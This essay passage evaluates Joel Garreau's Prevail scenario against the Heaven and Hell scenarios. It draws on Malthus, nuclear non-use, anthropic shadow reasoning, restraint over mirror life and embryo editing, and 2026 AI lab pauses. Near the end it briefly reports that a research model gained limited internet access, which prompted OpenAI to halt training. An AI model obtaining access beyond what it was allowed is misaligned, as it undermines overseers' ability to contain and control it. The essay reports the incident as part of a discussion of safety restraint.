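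The postscript has better evidence for a gap between technology and society. In 1966 *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 automation would mean no American had to work, and that each would receive a stipend of $30,000 to $40,000 in 1966 dollars. Lanier says productivity kept rising exponentially, but people still went to work. His possible reasons include public rejection of nuclear energy, population growth, increasing inequality, and a work ethic that law and habit kept in place. Kurzweil replied that one magazine's mistake doesn't discredit every discussion of trends. That is true, but *Time* had the technological trend about right and still got society wrong, which is the mistake Garreau thinks underlies the Heaven and Hell scenarios.

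In Garreau's prologue, by contrast, culture lags behind technology but eventually catches up. Besides the 1950s and 1960s, he cites the 1920s, a frivolous decade of cars, radios, telephones and refrigerators that led into the upheaval of the 1930s. He thought the upheaval due after the 1990s was just beginning.

Even with a lag of this kind, society would stay on the Curve. Suppose technology doubles every 18 months and society reflects the whole change ten years late. Society would always be about a hundredfold behind, but it would also be doubling every 18 months, so the lag would only delay Heaven or Hell by ten years.

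The Prevail scenario depends on a lasting gap between technological and social change, either because the social effects of technology grow more slowly than the technology or because they develop in a different direction. Garreau's chapter has a good example of the second case. The Malthusians expected industrial development to end in starvation, but the problem turned out to be obesity.

The decades he cites may fit a lasting gap between technological and social change better than they fit his own theory. If upheaval grew along with technology, the 1960s should have been far more turbulent than the 1930s, and it is hard to argue that they were. Still, two pairs of decades are very little evidence, and the Depression had many causes besides radios and refrigerators.

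In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a mechanism that could produce such a gap, though they developed their argument independently of Garreau. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will. For instance, AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the use of AI trails its invention by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

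They also find technological determinism on both sides of the debate, much as Garreau did in both the Heaven and Hell scenarios. Many AI executives predict a century of progress within a few years. Some of the industry's strongest critics share this determinism, so they concentrate on slowing the technology itself.

But Kapoor and his colleagues don't treat these bottlenecks as permanent. They want regulators to find faster ways of testing drugs so that patients benefit sooner, and each success would let society catch up. A new company built around AI would also have fewer habits to change, and its competitors might have to copy it. The bottleneck argument seems strongest where change has to wait for a regulator or for a patient's body to respond. It is weaker in programming, where a computer can often check whether the work succeeded and few outsiders have to approve a change.

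Some of the delay is deliberate. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, although these are safer than human drivers. They regard both as obstacles to progress. The bans and the resistance could still count towards Prevail if they do slow the technology, since Garreau's definition doesn't require people to choose wisely.

The social effect could also appear in jobs. Suppose hiring fell short of the earlier trend by one job in a hundred. That would be a serious loss for people trying to start a career, but it would be far less steep than the change in the technology. Researchers would also have to work out how much of the shortfall came from AI and how much from other causes, such as higher interest rates.

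### The four signs about pace

Twenty-one years of events now bear on the four of Garreau's early warning signs that concern pace.

The expectation that technologies would arrive later than forecast has held for human enhancement but not for AI. The Enhanced law students in Garreau's prologue would have been in class around 2020, but students still need sleep and forget things. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level software around 2030 looks much more reasonable now than it did in 2001.

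The reason a technology is late also matters. In the chapter, Garreau sorts failed predictions by cause. Robotic maids turned out to be more complicated than they sounded, and hotels in orbit never justified their cost. Bad experience put people off nuclear power, and the inventors of the paperless office misunderstood how people behave. In the last two cases, the forecasts failed because of how people responded, as Prevail predicts. Total recall seems to be late mostly because it is hard to build, so its absence gives Garreau's case little support.

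Moore's Law has become a less reliable guide, as he suggested it might. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the doubling was taking closer to two and a half years. At that rate, 30 years would bring a 4,000-fold increase instead of a million-fold one. AI companies got around the slowdown by running vast numbers of chips in parallel and spending far more money on them. This sign has largely come true, but it has done little to slow AI, the technology that Garreau's readers now worry about most.

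Software slowing technological change was a plausible sign of the Prevail scenario in 2005 and still looked plausible in 2015. By 2026 the sign had failed, because AI had become a way to produce software faster.

The remaining sign, little correlation between technical and social change, bears most directly on Prevail and is the hardest to judge. There is no agreed measure of social development, so it is easy to pick one that gives the answer one wants. A shortfall of one job in a hundred would be small beside the recent progress in AI. That would fit Garreau's chapter, but it is also what one would expect from his prologue just before an upheaval. Several years of hiring figures would help to tell a temporary lag from a lasting gap, provided researchers can separate the effect of AI from everything else. If society were only lagging, the part of the shortfall caused by AI would start to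 grow about as fast as the technology, whereas with a lasting gap it would level off or rise slowly while AI kept improving.

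## Why Garreau leans toward Prevail, and whether he is too optimistic

Garreau says in his prologue that he tries not to advocate any of the three scenarios, only to report them. He adds that if his interest in Prevail marks him as an optimist, "so be it". He later wrote that, as a humanist, he roots for it. He took the name Prevail from William Faulkner's Nobel Prize speech of December 1950. Faulkner complained that fear of the atomic bomb had left young writers with only one question, when they would be blown up, but he declared that humanity would prevail.

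Garreau thinks Prevail makes a better story than Heaven or Hell, but he prefers it mainly because it is more faithful to history. He sets out that history in the Prevail chapter and in his 2015 essay for Stratfor.

### The lessons Garreau draws from history

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population, unchecked, would double every 25 years while the food supply grew by only a fixed amount in each such period. Garreau treats the starvation that Malthus's followers expected as the standard example of a smooth projection that people kept from coming true. The projection failed partly because farmers learned, mostly through new technology, to grow far more food on the same land. But couples also began to have fewer children, and world population growth fell from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to under 1% today. Some governments pushed for smaller families, but much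 of the decline came from millions of couples deciding for themselves. Garreau doesn't mention falling birth rates, though they may be the best example of Prevail.

He also believes that ordinary people rise to an emergency because it is the right thing to do. His example is wartime Britain, the "nation of shopkeepers" that defied the Third Reich. He finds the same pattern in Exodus, *Casablanca*, *The Lord of the Rings* and especially *Huckleberry Finn*, whose hero helps a slave escape even though he expects to go to hell for it. People probably admire such behaviour, since these stories are popular, but the stories are weak evidence that anyone can count on it. Britain is a real case, but the English Channel, a large navy and government radar stations also helped it resist.

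In the 2015 essay, Garreau relies more on the example of nuclear weapons. He says nobody in the 1950s would have bet on 70 years without one being used "in anger". He is right about the mood. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that the novelist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within a decade a mathematical certainty unless the nuclear powers drastically disarmed, and that nobody seemed to find the claim extravagant. The powers built more warheads, and no nuclear war came. Schelling credited a convention against using the weapons, which grew stronger with each year that leaders kept to it. That supports Garreau's belief in human choice, but the people who kept the convention were mostly presidents, generals and diplomats, whereas he prefers responses that come from below.

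Garreau thinks the best example of a response from below followed the printing press. Someone looking ahead from 1200 would have seen marauding hordes and plague, and might have given up on humanity. Around 1450 the press gave Europeans a new way to store and share ideas, and Garreau credits it with the Renaissance, the Enlightenment, democracy and science. No king planned this, and the church opposed some of it.

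Garreau is surely right that printing helped people solve problems together. But the Renaissance was under way in Italy before Gutenberg printed anything, and the Enlightenment came some 250 years after the press. In between, printers helped to spread the Reformation, and more than a century of religious wars followed. The plague that Garreau's observer might have feared did arrive and killed at least a third of Europe's people, so humanity prevailed over it only in the sense that most people survived.

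In the chapter, Garreau also quotes, as grounds for hope, a remark often attributed to Churchill, that Americans do the right thing once they have exhausted every other possibility. But he doesn't consider that people can learn from their mistakes only if they survive them and have time to correct them. Britain could fight on after losing at Dunkirk, but an engineered pandemic or a self-replicating machine might not allow a second attempt, which is what worried Joy.

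Bradley, a working biologist, thought Garreau had talked to too many visionaries and too few of the researchers who spend careers on modest discoveries. He expected human nature to change through many nearly imperceptible steps, at least where the change depends on genetics and cell biology. If he is right, people will have longer to muddle through than Garreau's chapters on the Curve suggest.

### The second curve

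Garreau wrote the Stratfor essay after Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others had warned that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. He thought they were doing the species a favour, but he also thought many technologists had swung from predicting Heaven to predicting Hell because those were the only futures they could imagine.

Garreau concedes that if people wait for Congress or a learned university centre to respond at the usual pace while technology accelerates, they will fall further and further behind. In the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *As Technological Change Accelerates, Can Policy Keep Up?*, he said that in that case "we're obviously toast". But if bottom-up human responses are also speeding up, along what he calls a second curve, he writes in the essay that "we have a shot". In the discussion he described this only as an optimistic hope.

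Society's response to a technology can speed up and still fall behind. Suppose a technology doubles in power every 18 months and society's ability to cope with it doubles every three years. After 15 years the technology will be about a thousand times as powerful, but society will be only 32 times as capable. To keep up, society's ability to cope has to grow as fast as the technology, and Garreau gives no measure of either that would let anyone compare them. Comparing growth rates may also be the wrong test, because a treaty against a dangerous experiment can keep working without growing stronger every year, provided it is in place before anyone runs the experiment.

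The second curve also departs from Lanier, who told Garreau that connection between people was rising gradually and not accelerating. In 2005 Garreau described Lanier's measure as an increase in the "quantity, quality, variety and complexity" of the ways people connect. In 2015 he used the same four nouns as a test for Prevail, but asked whether the increase was exponential. This creates a problem for his whole scheme, because he had faulted the Heaven and Hell scenarios for projecting a smooth curve onto human affairs, and his hope for Prevail now depends on one too.

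Garreau's evidence for Prevail is thin. He cites eBay, where more than 100 million people trade without a leader, and Wikipedia, which he says amplifies people's minds. He admits he has no idea what Twitter is for, but he likes the thought of it upsetting every tyrant in the Middle East. That was already a poor example by 2015, because the Egyptian army had retaken power in 2013.

Garreau tried to speed up the second curve through the Prevail Project, which he directed at Arizona State University's law school. He described it to ASU News as a worldwide attempt to help society respond at least as fast as technology changes. Its website had discussion groups on topics like human enhancement and building stronger communities, and it encouraged readers to become authors. In the Stratfor essay he asks readers to become "the DARPA of the second curve", after the Pentagon agency where he had spent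 a year as a reporter. This is an odd model for a bottom-up movement, since the government funds DARPA and sets its mission. He had also told the Council on Foreign Relations that the government had so far funded most of the response to new technology, and praised the US Navy for its work on the ethics of armed robots. He was still discussing human enhancement in a January 2024 podcast interview, *Humanist Joel Garreau believes humanity is poised for radical evolution*.

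His most striking example of a fast response is United Airlines Flight 93. On 11 September 2001 the passengers learned by phone that hijackers had flown other planes into buildings, and they decided on their own to attack the hijackers. The plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field, short of its target in Washington. Garreau writes that the passengers diagnosed and cured their society's ills in under an hour, and that although they all died, "they prevailed."

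The 40 passengers and crew probably saved many lives on the ground. But they prevailed only in the sense that they protected people outside the plane. If a technology threatened everyone at once, a response that killed all the responders would be a defeat.

The passengers on Flight 93 also had information that earlier victims lacked. According to the 9/11 Commission's report (2004), their plane took off more than 25 minutes late, and both towers of the World Trade Center were burning by the time the hijackers attacked. The people on the first two planes had no way of knowing what the hijackers intended. The delay therefore mattered on Flight 93, along with the passengers' courage and quick thinking.

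### Skill, luck and survivors

Garreau knows that pessimists attribute humanity's escapes to luck. He answers in the essay that when a species "manages to create its own luck for millennia", one has to start wondering how.

The nuclear record is too short to settle this. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 70 years without one would have been about 49% (0.99^70). If people had managed the weapons much better, and the yearly risk had been 0.1%, that chance would have been 93%. So 70 years without nuclear war are less than twice as likely under good management as under bad. Someone who began by thinking the two equally probable should end up about 65% confident that the management was good. The record does count heavily against much larger risks, since at 5% a year the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 70 years would have been below 3%.

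A longer record would not necessarily fix the problem, because only survivors can look back. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom showed how this could distort estimates of risk. If half of 200 planets suffered a catastrophe that left observers alive only one time in ten, 110 planets would still have observers, and only ten of those planets would have the catastrophe in their history. Observers across the 110 planets would estimate its frequency at one in eleven, when it was really one in two.

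The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), rejecting the analogy with ordinary survivorship bias. A safe world is more likely than a dangerous one to contain a species with a long history, so survival is still some evidence of safety. The selection effect also matters less for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. The short record is a bigger problem there. The selection effect matters more for Garreau's "millennia", if he means that humanity has a talent for avoiding extinction.

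Near misses are better evidence about skill and luck than the number of years without nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. Garreau could fairly cite him as an ordinary man who did the right thing under enormous pressure. But Petrov later said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm. If so, Petrov's judgment showed skill, but it was luck that he was on duty that night.

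Nobody has detected other intelligent life, and Garreau ends his essay by wondering whether every intelligent species eventually takes control of its own evolution and whether "everybody else flunked" this final exam. That possibility weakens his own case, because most of the species that failed presumably also had long records of muddling through.

### Thompson's missing chapters

Thompson prefers Prevail to Heaven and Hell, but he thinks Garreau drinks too deeply of the "transhumanist elixir". His objections are religious in origin. He believes people can be transformed through their relationship with God, and he thinks Garreau neglects this possibility. He also believes that human decisions tend to be self-centred, which he says is an established fact as well as a doctrine. He points out that many of Garreau's examples of new technology come from DARPA, which develops them for military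 purposes. He concludes that the book would have been more balanced with a chapter called "Flounder" to counter "Prevail", and one called "Limit" to counter the chapter on transcending human nature.

The point about selfishness holds without the theology. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, studies the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, who were contemporaries of Garreau's British shopkeepers and mostly middle-aged Germans from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander told them to shoot the Jews of a Polish village and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen of some 500 accepted at once, and the rest of the battalion went on to kill around 1,500 people. Overwhelming pressure brought out the worst in these ordinary people, even though they could have refused.

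Garreau acknowledged to the Council on Foreign Relations that although the Luddites did move to the cities and find better jobs, there was a good deal of war and revolution along the way, which people now smooth out into a curve. He also recalled that mass unemployment in the last century made both fascism and the New Deal attractive to many people. These examples provide most of the material for a "Flounder" chapter, describing a future in which people do choose, but mostly for themselves, and end up with neither a catastrophe nor anything they would have wanted. Such a chapter seems at least as faithful to history as Prevail.

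### Have people held back?

Five of Garreau's nine early warning signs concern restraint, by individual researchers or by whole societies. His model for a global agreement to slow a technology is the non-use of nuclear weapons. This is a less demanding standard than it sounds, because people prevented the use of the weapons but several countries still built them.

Mirror life is the clearest case of researchers stopping voluntarily. Every known organism builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, and it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued that nobody should create such an organism without strong evidence that it would be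 safe, and they asked funders not to support the attempt. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

The agreement has had some practical effect, because at least one laboratory changed its research. It is less clear that the scientists have slowed the technology. They estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody had to abandon a discovery they were close to making. They also supported continued work on mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Progress on those molecules could make a mirror cell easier to build, and the agreement will not be fully tested unless a laboratory gets close to building one.

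Heritable genome editing, which changes embryos in ways their descendants would inherit, has already faced such a test. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed something similar in 2019, his country's health ministry called it premature and the plan stalled. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed the policies of 106 countries. They found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none explicitly permitted it.

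On this evidence, global agreement has slowed a human enhancement technology, which is what Garreau asked for. He would still want to know whether the work had moved abroad. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American company with $30 million for research on embryo editing, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would establish safety first. If it or a competitor eventually offered edited babies from a country that allowed it, the other countries' bans would fail by Garreau's standard. The restraint has also required fairly little sacrifice so far, because most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one.

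Refusing money from the military or corporations is a weaker sign than the others. Geoffrey Hinton left the United States for Canada in the 1980s partly because he didn't want Pentagon funding. He then did much of the work on neural networks that made modern AI possible. His refusal was sincere and required a sacrifice, but it did not slow the technology.

Two leading AI developers paused or delayed some of their own work in 2026 for the sake of safety. OpenAI reported in *Managing Frontier AI Risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and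 alignment.

But Garreau's definition requires an effect on the technology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. According to Amodei, smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, which doesn't bind the company's competitors. Garreau's definition excludes moving the Curve from one part of the world to another, and here the work can move to a nearby company. Cascio complained that Garreau underplayed competition between countries, and competition between companies has the same effect.

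That estimate covers only timing. The extra work on security and alignment could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Garreau counts speeding up good change as well as slowing bad change, so the pause might still qualify if that work succeeds. But it does very little to slow AI unless the other developers stop too. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the same essay outlines legislation for frontier developers that would let the government block risky training.
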